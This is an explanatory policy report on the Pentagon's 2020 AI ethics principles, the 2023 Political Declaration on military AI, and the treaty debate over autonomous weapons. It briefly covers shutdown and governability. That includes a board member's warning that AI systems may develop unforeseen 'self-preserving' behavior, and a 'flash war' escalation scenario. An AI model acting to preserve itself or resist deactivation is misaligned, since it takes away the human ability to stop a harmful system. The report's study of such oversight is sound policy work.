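# The Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

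## How the Pentagon came to adopt five AI principles

The AI Ethical Principles of the US Department of Defense are five short statements about how the department should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), which is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them on 24 February 2020, four months after an advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, recommended a slightly longer version. They cover weapons and software for maintenance, logistics and personnel decisions. In 2023 the United States put similar language into the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that it invited other governments to endorse. People still dispute how much of the Declaration comes from the five principles, what endorsement has changed in other countries, and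 whether the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, follows the principles itself.

### Why Pentagon leaders wanted principles

The immediate background was a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to sort drone video, with Google as its partner. Officials said the software would only reduce human analysts' workload. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), they also acknowledged that the wider aim was to help the military do its work better, which sometimes means killing people. *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*, by the arms control scholar Michael Klare, reports that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project in May 2018. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. This was a serious setback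 for the Pentagon, which expected to buy much of its AI from private companies.

Existing policy also left a gap, because Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covered autonomy in weapon systems but not most other military uses of AI. Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One that a public set of principles would help clarify the Pentagon's intentions. Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, said that the request came from inside the department, in particular from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and had the full support of Jim Mattis, Esper's predecessor. Marcuse also said that a published list would ease suspicion in Silicon Valley.

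### The board and its study

The Defense Innovation Board was an independent committee of outside experts, founded in 2016 to advise the secretary of defense. It could recommend but not decide, and it did not speak for the department. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its members included the computer designer Danny Hillis, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and a serving Google vice president, Milo Medin. The board therefore came largely from the industry that the Pentagon hoped to win back. (It no longer exists in that form: in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with another advisory body, the War Department (2026) announced.)

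Pentagon leaders gave the board its task in July 2018, and the study took 15 months. According to *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board's report to Esper, the board considered input from more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. It held three expert roundtables and two public listening sessions. It also ran a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for a plan's weak points, and a tabletop exercise that tested the draft on realistic policy scenarios.

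The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a much longer paper published alongside the report, lists a broad range of participants, including people from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Taking part did not imply endorsement. In a separate session, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians closely questioned the draft, and the board used their comments to guard against any loss of military effectiveness.

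Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that the Defense Innovation Board settled on five principles from a list of 25 drafts. The board approved them without dissent on 31 October 2019 at Georgetown University. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) show that the discussion before the vote centered on whether AI systems need an off switch. Hillis thought they do, and warned that AI systems can develop behavior that their designers did not foresee and that is sometimes "self-preserving".

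### The law underneath

The board presented its principles as an addition to existing law, chiefly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The Pentagon usually calls it the law of war. It consists of treaties, including the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary rules, which arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The Pentagon's manual lists five foundations: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honor. Distinction requires forces to tell military targets apart from civilians. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

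The Defense Innovation Board explained that these duties fall on the person using a weapon, not on the weapon itself. That person must determine whether the target is lawful, comply with the law and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Commanders may use AI to help them do so. But the law of armed conflict does not cover promotion systems or forecasts of engine failures, and it offers engineers little guidance on how to document or test machine learning. The five principles were meant to apply both in combat and outside it.

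### The five principles in plain words

*Responsible* means that people answer for what military AI does, because a machine cannot. The board described three layers of responsibility. The first falls on the people who design, buy and test a system. The second falls on commanders and operators during hostilities, who need to know enough about the system to make an informed choice. The third applies after the fighting, through discipline for individuals and liability for the state.

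*Equitable* means that the department works against unintended bias. The board avoided the more common word "fairness" because the military seeks an unfair advantage in combat. It expected the principle to matter most outside combat, for instance where promotion software learns from biased personnel records. Some bias is deliberate and desirable, such as a targeting system's bias toward targeting enemy combatants and away from targeting civilians.

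To be *traceable*, a system needs records that let the right people find out how developers built it, what data they used and how it works. The board suggested data sheets for datasets, logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and reviews after deployment.

A *reliable* system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its time in service. The board acknowledged that traditional tests are not sufficient for some systems that keep learning in the field, and that when many AI systems interact, adequate testing "may in fact be impossible".

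*Governable* means that a system can detect when it is about to do unintended harm and that there is a way to stop it. The board did not call for a guaranteed off switch on every system. It noted in a footnote that the military already uses some weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, so a stricter standard for AI might constrain the department.

### What changed between the two versions

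Esper kept the five headings but changed every sentence under them. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the "spirit and intent" had survived. Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which led the Pentagon's AI work at the time. The final wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

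| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" | Firmer |
| Responsible | "human beings" | "DoD personnel" | May loosen |
| Responsible | "judgment" | "judgment and care" | Widens |
| Responsible | Covers "outcomes" | No mention of outcomes | Loosens |
| Equitable | "avoid" bias | "minimize" bias | Loosens |
| Equitable | Bias that would harm persons | Any unintended bias | Widens, but loses its stated purpose |
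| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | Widens |
| Reliable | "robustness" | "effectiveness" | Loosens |
| Reliable | "domain of use" | "uses" | Rewords |
| Governable | "harm or disruption" | "consequences" | Widens |
| Governable | "human or automated" shutdown | Shutdown, by unstated means | Rewords, with less detail |
| Governable | "escalatory or other behavior" | "behavior" | Rewords, with less detail |

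The Pentagon loosened the board's text most clearly by dropping the word "outcomes". Officials can develop, deploy and use a system properly and still get a bad result, and under the board's text somebody remained responsible for that result. International humanitarian law still assigns responsibility in armed conflict, so the omission matters most outside it. The change from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" is harder to judge, but it could exclude contractors, who build much of the software.

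"Minimize" is weaker than "avoid", but the difference is smaller than it seems, because the board had asked only for "deliberate steps" to avoid bias and accepted that every system contains some bias through the choice of data and measures. Minimizing bias is perhaps a more realistic aim, but it is also easier to claim, since an office can reduce a bias somewhat and leave the rest.

Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" changes what testers have to look for. An effective system does its job, but only a robust one keeps doing it when the inputs are strange or an enemy is trying to fool it. The board had listed such attacks among its worries. The adopted text still requires "safety" and "security", which partly make up for the loss of "robustness".

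Other edits extend the principles. Shanahan cited the phrase "relevant personnel" as proof that the Pentagon had gone further than its advisers. The phrase can cover commanders and operators as well as engineers, though the department decides who is relevant. Read literally, the principle on bias also became broader when the reference to harm to persons was deleted. The board's version covered only bias that would hurt someone, while the adopted version also covers bias that merely wastes money or sends spare parts to the wrong base. But the adopted version no longer identifies whom the principle is meant to protect, and an office short of time could concentrate on the biases that damage performance.

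The shutdown clause attracted the most suspicion. Air Force Times singled out the removal of "human or automated" as a change that might trouble critics of military AI. But the board's phrase was itself a compromise, and an automated off switch would have satisfied it, so it never guaranteed a human one. The final text requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system but does not specify who or what must do so. It also drops the reminder that shutdown may have to be automatic when events move too fast for a person.

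Similarly, deleting "escalatory" does not narrow the clause, because the board's wording, "escalatory or other behavior", already covered all behavior. But the deletion removes from the 2020 text the one danger the board had named. The supporting document discusses a possible "flash war", in which opposing AI systems drive each other into conflict before anyone can intervene, and proposes safeguards similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges.

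### Twelve recommendations, and one about permanence

The board attached twelve recommendations to its principles. Four concern governance: formal adoption of the principles, a senior steering committee, a method for ranking uses of AI by risk, and reviews of whether the department was implementing the principles properly. Two concern skills: training across the armed forces and support for AI engineering as a discipline. Three are for research on deterrence and escalation, on the reproducibility of AI results, and, in partnership with universities, on safety. Two are for reliability benchmarks and better testing methods. The last is for an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

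The Defense Innovation Board's first recommendation, which bears on all the others, was that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center advise the secretary on the "policy issuances" that would "ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. An issuance is a formal policy document, such as a directive, that remains in force until the department cancels or replaces it. The board had a model in the directive the Pentagon uses to carry out its obligations under international humanitarian law, which provides for training, the reporting of alleged violations, investigations and corrective action. Principles that exist only as an announcement have no such procedures, and new leaders can stop mentioning them, as happened in the AI strategy of January 2026, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

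The board also said it had designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". Taken literally, the second claim is hard to reconcile with a principle that requires testing, since testing ought to keep some systems out of service. The board more plausibly meant that the principles would not rule out any type of weapon or mission. During the consultation, some members of the public had asked for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, and none of the five principles contains one.

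### Early reactions

Outside commentators disagreed about whether such broad language could bind anyone. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, written after the board's vote, noted that the recommendations were non-binding but predicted that the department would implement a substantial number of them. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized the adopted text for containing little about the battlefield.

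PBS News Hour's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reports that the sociologist Lucy Suchman, who had taken part in the board's consultations, worried about "ethics-washing" and objected that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The objection is sound, but it applies as much to the board's draft as to the lawyers' revision, since both call for people to exercise "appropriate" judgment and have an "appropriate" understanding of the technology. According to the same article, Shanahan said the principles were intentionally broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and handcuff soldiers. He also said the principles were already helping to regain support from technology companies.

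Klare (2020), who also took part in the consultations, was more hopeful in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*. Klare thought the five principles "could go a long way" toward reducing the risks critics had identified, provided the Pentagon implemented them fully. That would mean teaching them to all the military personnel involved and holding contractors to them when they design new systems. In May 2020, Klare found that this work had barely begun, while the purchase of AI-enabled weapons was moving ahead at top speed.

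## How much of the Declaration comes from the five principles

Seven of the Declaration's ten measures, D to J, follow the five principles closely and in places word for word. The other three, A to C, have no counterpart in the principles. This mix supports two views of where the Declaration came from.

One view is that the Declaration is the Pentagon's list of principles with "States" in place of "the Department". Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, comes close to this view in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writing that the first version "essentially restated the principles from other U.S. policy documents". Another view is that the five principles are one source among several, alongside Directive 3000.09, NATO's 2021 principles and international humanitarian law. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*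 (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, treats the Declaration as an international version of both the Pentagon's texts and NATO's.

Pentagon officials have also traced the Declaration to more than the five principles. Sasha Baker, then the department's policy chief, said in a statement published by Joint Base San Antonio that the Declaration builds on the department's ethical principles and on its policies on autonomy in weapons. Michael Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, described a "through line" from Pentagon policy to the Declaration in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Horowitz had led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 and, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, wrote the Declaration. Boulanin, however, reports in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that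 the United States worked on the text with a few other countries.

### The ten measures

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* opens with a preamble. It states that military use of AI must comply with applicable international law and must be accountable, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control". According to the ten measures that follow, states should:

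- **A:** ensure that their military organizations "adopt and implement these principles";
- **B:** take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help protect civilians;
- **C:** ensure that senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons;
- **D:** take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias";
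- **E:** ensure that relevant personnel "exercise appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI;
- **F:** ensure that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are "transparent to and auditable by" their relevant defense personnel;
- **G:** train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits, make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
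- **H:** give each AI capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it to fulfill them;
- **I:** test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously over the whole life cycle, and ensure that systems which keep learning do not lose critical safety features;
- **J:** adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, for example by deactivating the system.

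Like the five principles, the Declaration's measures apply well beyond weapons. The 2023 commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, by Pentagon officials Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks, lists payroll, recruiting and intelligence analysis among the uses the measures cover. Steene, a policy adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, but Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the Army, was not involved.

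### What the drafters copied, softened and added

The table compares the Declaration's measures with the 2020 wording, as reproduced in *A Closer Look*, a summary by the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). In every row, the Declaration uses "should" where the Pentagon wrote "will".

| 2020 principle | Measure | Copied | Softened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | E | Care in "development, deployment, and use" | "Judgment"; the statement that personnel remain responsible | Explicit mention of weapons |
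| Equitable | D | "Steps to minimize unintended bias" | "Deliberate" becomes "proactive" | Nothing |
| Traceable | F | Transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation | Nothing of substance | Nothing of substance |
| Traceable | G | Personnel must understand the technology | Covers users and approvers, not developers | Training; automation bias |
| Reliable | H | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | Nothing | Nothing |
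| Reliable | I | Life-cycle testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" | Nothing | "Rigorous" testing; checks on systems that keep learning |
| Governable | H | Engineering for "intended functions" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Governable | J | Detecting unintended consequences; shutdown | Both become examples | Safeguards against failures in general |
| None | A, B, C | | | Adoption; legal compliance; senior oversight |

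Only measure D has a documented origin. Steene and Jenks write that it "is based on" the principle "Equitable". They make no such statement about measures E to J, but the wording of most of these is strong evidence that they also came from the five principles. Measure H, for instance, joins the first clause of "Reliable" to the first clause of "Governable" and adds almost nothing.

NATO's six principles, which cover lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and bias, are another possible source for the Declaration. The American Journal of International Law article finds them "substantially similar" to the Pentagon's, so a phrase that appears in all three documents could have come from either earlier text. Where those two texts differ, the Declaration's wording sometimes indicates which one its drafters followed. NATO calls for testing of "safety, security, and robustness".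 The Pentagon's principle and the Declaration's measure I both have "effectiveness" in place of "robustness", so the drafters probably worked from the Pentagon's text.

Measure J is closer to NATO's wording than to the Pentagon's. The 2020 principle requires the Pentagon to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO asks for the ability to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", when systems "demonstrate unintended behaviour". Measure J also treats disengagement and deactivation as examples, and its final clause is nearly the same as NATO's. It is looser than NATO's version because the ability to respond is itself only an example of an appropriate safeguard.

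Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility by arguing that safeguards should match the consequences of failure. They have a point, since the 2020 principle, read literally, requires a shutdown function even for payroll software. They also mention space-launch vehicles, where an automated self-destruct system can react faster than a person. But measure J lets each state decide which safeguards are appropriate, so a government could field a dangerous system with no means of stopping it and still claim to have followed the measure.

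The additions in G and I address problems that the 2020 text covers only in general terms. An operator who understands a system well can still stop checking its answers, and a system that passed its tests can change afterward. The Pentagon's influence was clearest on the technical side. When endorsing states divided the work in 2024, the United States and Bahrain led the group on H, I and J. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Pentagon official Madeline Mortelmans said the department felt it had a "particular comparative advantage" in those areas.

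### Where A, B and C come from

Measure A concerns adopting principles, and the Pentagon had already adopted its own in 2020. Measure B is based on international humanitarian law. None of the five principles mentions law, which the Defense Innovation Board took as given. NATO's principle of lawfulness is a closer match, although it also refers to human rights law, which Measure B does not. Besides legal reviews, Steene and Jenks suggest training and procedures for reporting violations, as in the Pentagon's law-of-war directive.

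The remaining measures probably do not come from international humanitarian law, and the best evidence is the US government's own position. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2023, a draft text called for systems to be reliable, explainable and traceable. Boulanin reports that the United States and the United Kingdom opposed the wording because it was not grounded in international humanitarian law, even though both had adopted similar principles at home.

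The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 are the obvious precedent for Measure C. Steene and Jenks give them as an example of the oversight that C calls for. This is weaker evidence than their statement about D, since an example need not be a source. The reviews date from the original directive of 2012, eight years before the five principles.

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect three weeks before the United States unveiled the Declaration. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and aims to make failures less likely and less serious. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, a weapon must also perform adequately under realistic conditions, its use must comply with the law of war, and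 any AI in it must be consistent with the five principles.

An autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, generally needs a senior review as well. Horowitz explained at the CSIS event that several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both before development and before fielding. The directive does not ban any weapon outright. It exempts some categories from the review, such as systems that defend a base against many missiles at once, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reports that Horowitz would not say whether any had gone through the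 revised process.

Measure C is broader than the directive because it covers all high-consequence AI. This could include software that recommends targets to a human officer, although such software is not an autonomous weapon. But C is also looser, because senior officials must "oversee" development and deployment without having to approve or reject a system at any fixed point.

The directive and the principles overlap because the 2023 rewrite added the principles to the directive, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported. Some ideas could therefore have reached the Declaration through both. This overlap cannot explain C, because the principles contain nothing about senior review.

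### From twelve measures to ten

The United States published the first version on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced its twelve measures. The revision deleted the measure on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions among endorsing states to the commitments at the end. It also dropped a line about applying the measures to exports of military AI. The drafters merged no measures, although Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst, describes the revision as a consolidation in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024). The final text still promises further talks, although Depp writes that states abandoned that promise.

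Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department appears to have explained the edits publicly, so readers have to infer the reasons from the wording and from what governments said elsewhere.

The deleted measure called for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. It did not come from the five principles. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made the same pledge in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Depp says the measure was removed because some signatories feared that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimize the weapons.

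Depp cites no official or document for this explanation, but later US diplomacy fits it. Horowitz invited nuclear-armed states to make the pledge, and in May 2024 another official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to do so, The News International reported. But a summit in Seoul that September adopted a non-binding text with a similar provision, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Most of the countries taking part had no nuclear weapons, so the objection cannot have been universal.

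The change to measure E bears more directly on the five principles. The February version called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", while the final version calls only for appropriate care. The deleted phrase echoed both the principle "Responsible" and Directive 3000.09. Measure G still mentions judgment, but only as something users and approvers are trained for. A state could train its operators to make good judgments and then buy a system that leaves them very little to decide. The American phrase may have been cut to avoid an argument, since many governments at the United Nations talks preferred to speak of human *control*.

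Measure A changed in the opposite direction. The February text asked states to "adopt, publish, and implement principles" for responsible military AI, and a government could have satisfied it with its own list. The final text refers to "these principles", which most plausibly means the Declaration's own measures. On that reading, endorsing states have less freedom over content, and the Pentagon's five principles, which would have satisfied the February version of A, are no longer enough because they lack B and C. The final text also drops "publish" from the measure, although a closing commitment to release "appropriate information" partly replaces it.

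The wording of measure D changed from "deliberate" steps against bias, the Pentagon's term since 2020, to "proactive" steps, NATO's term. Depp thinks "proactive" stresses fixing bias before it appears, and attributes most of the small edits to negotiation. More than half of the states that had signed by March 2024 were European, and many of them had already accepted "proactive" in NATO, so it was easy to agree on. Steene and Jenks note the similarity to NATO's text but don't say that the drafters borrowed from it.

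Other revisions fit no single pattern. Restoring the word "transparent" brought Measure F closer to the Pentagon's text. Measure J was softened from the February version, which had repeated the Pentagon's shutdown duty almost verbatim and added other safeguards. Allies may have wanted the softer wording, but the United States may have too. At the May 2023 talks, US and British diplomats had opposed requiring that people be able to interrupt an autonomous weapon where feasible, arguing that existing law does not demand this.

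### A worked example: an image-recognition tool

Suppose an army uses software to find military vehicles in drone video. Human analysts check the results and decide what to report. When an image is too blurred, the software labels the object "uncertain". The army tests the software on footage from a snowy region. Six months later, a team retrains it on footage from a desert. The new version finds more tanks, but it rarely uses the "uncertain" label, and it identifies some farm trucks as missile launchers with high confidence.

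Under the 2020 principles, the team remains responsible for the new version. It has to take steps against bias, for instance by checking whether the desert footage contains enough civilian vehicles, and document the data and the changes. Testing must continue throughout the life cycle, so the team also has to retest the software for a defined use that includes deserts. The software needs a way to detect unintended consequences, and somebody or something must be able to switch it off.

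Measure I calls for the same tests but also covers the "uncertain" label, a safety feature that retraining has degraded. A team working from the 2020 text might measure overall accuracy, see an improvement and stop. That would be a poor reading of a principle that covers safety, but the mistake would be harder to excuse under the Declaration.

Measure G adds a duty to train the analysts, who may have stopped looking closely at the video after six months of mostly correct labels, to guard against that habit. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, warned of the related danger of a military moving an AI system to a new setting without adapting it. Here the team did adapt the software, but the adaptation caused the fault.

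The Declaration is more lenient about shutdown than the 2020 principles, which require the army to have a means of deactivating the software. Under the Declaration, the army could instead have a second analyst check every label and call that an appropriate safeguard.

If commanders use the labels to choose targets, measures B and C also call for legal safeguards and senior oversight. Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review, because people still decide whether to attack. If an attack hits a farm truck, the personnel involved remain responsible for the software under the 2020 principles. Measure E calls only for them to take appropriate care, and the Declaration mentions accountability only in its preamble.

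## What other governments accepted by endorsing the Declaration

A government that endorses the Declaration makes six political promises and takes on no new legal duties. The promises close the text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and use a firmer verb than the ten measures. The measures describe what states "should" do, while endorsing states "will":

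- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussing responsible and lawful use with one another;
- promote effective implementation of the measures, and refine them or add new ones;
- engage the rest of the international community, "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" in other forums.

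Diplomats generally use "shall" for legal duties and "will" for political ones. A state that ignores the measures therefore breaks a promise but not the law, unless its conduct also violates international humanitarian law, which binds it anyway.

The promise to publish is the easiest one for outsiders to check, but each government decides what is appropriate to release. The Declaration sets no deadline or format, creates no body to receive reports, and provides for no inspections or penalties. Measure F requires auditable records, but only the state's own defense personnel need access to them. Governments also have some freedom to decide what counts as AI. The final paragraph defines the term but describes the concept as "subject to a range of interpretations", so a military could argue that an older automated system does not count as AI.

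### Who endorsed it and who stayed out

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, as Steene and Jenks recount. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47 later that month. In January 2024, Horowitz counted 51, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop. The March counts were 53 in GovConExec and 54 in Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The State Department's list reached 58 in November 2024.

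The South China Morning Post observed in November 2023 that China was "notably absent". The list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that month also lacks Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France had endorsed the Declaration. Horowitz was proud that the group went beyond "the usual suspects", and it includes Libya, Liberia and Malawi, as well as Iceland, which has no army. The number of endorsing states is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world's military AI the Declaration covers.

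### The case for a non-binding text

Supporters value the speed of a political declaration. The United States published its first version in February 2023, and dozens of states had endorsed a revised text by November. By then, UN talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for nine years without producing a treaty. No parliament had to ratify the Declaration, and endorsing states can also add measures without ratification as the technology changes.

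They also point to its broader coverage. The UN weapons talks cover lethal autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a human officer, sorts intelligence or ranks candidates for promotion. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that legal reviews, adequate training and auditable methods are "bedrock principles" for every use, "whether it's in the back office or on the battlefield". This advantage has shrunk somewhat. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026.

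The third argument is that the Declaration "creates a community for all states to exchange best practices", as Baker, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in a statement quoted by Vergun. A small military that buys its AI abroad may have few people who can test it. It could learn a good deal from a military with years of experience, and a ban on certain weapons would not meet that need.

These arguments reflect the US view that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that states mainly need guidance on how to apply it. In May 2023 the United States joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain in proposing draft articles for the UN talks, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The articles set out how existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to these weapons. The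 other states did not adopt them.

### The case for a treaty

Campaigners and a clear majority of states in the UN talks want binding rules on autonomous weapons. They want to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, and they doubt that existing law does so clearly enough. A UN resolution of November 2025, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, also cites the wider dangers of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of such weapons to armed groups.

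A list of good practices does little about these dangers. A government can train its operators, document its data and test its software thoroughly, and still field a weapon that chooses human targets by itself. The Declaration also does nothing to stop a country's next government from abandoning it.

Supporters of the Declaration can reply that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that the countries developing the most advanced weapons are the least likely to join. This objection is serious, but it also applies to the Declaration, which China and Russia have not endorsed. A treaty would also be subject to the same verification problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need access to secret software and test records to know whether a drone can attack without a human decision. Campaigners have the better argument on permanence, because a new government would find it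 harder to leave a treaty than to stop mentioning a declaration.

Many governments have endorsed the Declaration while also seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria helps lead the endorsing states' working groups. It also sponsored the 2024 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and in 2026 joined six other countries in proposing treaty negotiations. France, Germany, Italy and Ireland have likewise endorsed the Declaration and called for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Declaration allows this because its last commitment does not affect other discussions.

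### The deadlock in Geneva

Both sides cite the UN talks as evidence. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In 2016 the members set up an expert group, and in 2019 they endorsed the non-binding guiding principles it had drafted. But they could not agree on how to define the weapons or on whether the outcome of the talks should be binding.

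In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which postponed the dispute. The Dutch chair then developed a draft over several sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

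At the decisive meeting, a review conference in November 2026, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposing a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

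That majority was not enough to overcome opposition from Russia, which blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists blamed both Russia and the United States, though Russia reportedly played the larger part in the final days.

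Supporters of the Declaration can cite the result as proof that a treaty takes too long. Campaigners can answer that the United States helped cause the delay. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the United States, India, Israel and Russia among the powers that have exploited the consensus rule. This answer weakens the supporters' argument when American officials make it, but much less when it comes from a country such as Austria, which endorsed a voluntary text while continuing to press for a treaty.

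### What endorsing states have done

The best-documented result of endorsement is the first plenary, which the State Department and the Pentagon held at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, according to CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. Delegates came from 46 endorsing states, though several other endorsing states did not attend. Another 14 countries sent observers.

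Breaking Defense reported that the agenda "drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach", including the five principles and an online toolkit for officials that the department had released in 2023. Besides the American and Bahraini working group on testing, delegates formed two more, led by Austria, Canada and Portugal. The five countries were to work on guidelines for implementation, which the whole group would discuss in 2025. This was useful preparation, but its effect depends on whether militaries later adopted what the working groups produced.

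The Declaration may also have influenced other international texts. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, more than 60 countries backed a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI. South Korean officials said its content was largely similar to the Declaration's, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. This similarity does not prove borrowing, because NATO and several governments had published comparable principles before either document.

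National policies raise the same difficulty. Britain published five AI principles for defense in June 2022, eight months before the first version of the Declaration. Its November 2024 directive on dependable AI sets out how defense staff should apply those principles. Britain may well satisfy most of the ten measures, but largely through work it had begun before the Declaration.

Japan, which is outside NATO, endorsed the Declaration in November 2023. In June 2025 its defense ministry issued guidelines on responsible AI in the development of military equipment. They call for legal and technical reviews of high-risk projects, which fits measures B and I. The timing is compatible with American influence, but Japan had also taken part in the summits at The Hague and Seoul, so the Declaration was at most one of several influences.

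Better evidence would be a country that had no policy on military AI and then adopted one citing the Declaration. Training against automation bias would be especially useful evidence, because the Pentagon's five principles do not mention it. The Declaration set up no common register of national policies, so finding such cases requires searching government by government.

### American policy since January 2025

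The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement since the change of administration in January 2025. The endorsing states had planned to reconvene in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did. If they no longer meet, their commitment to continued discussion means little, and they lose the chance to share practices, which supporters considered a main benefit of the Declaration.

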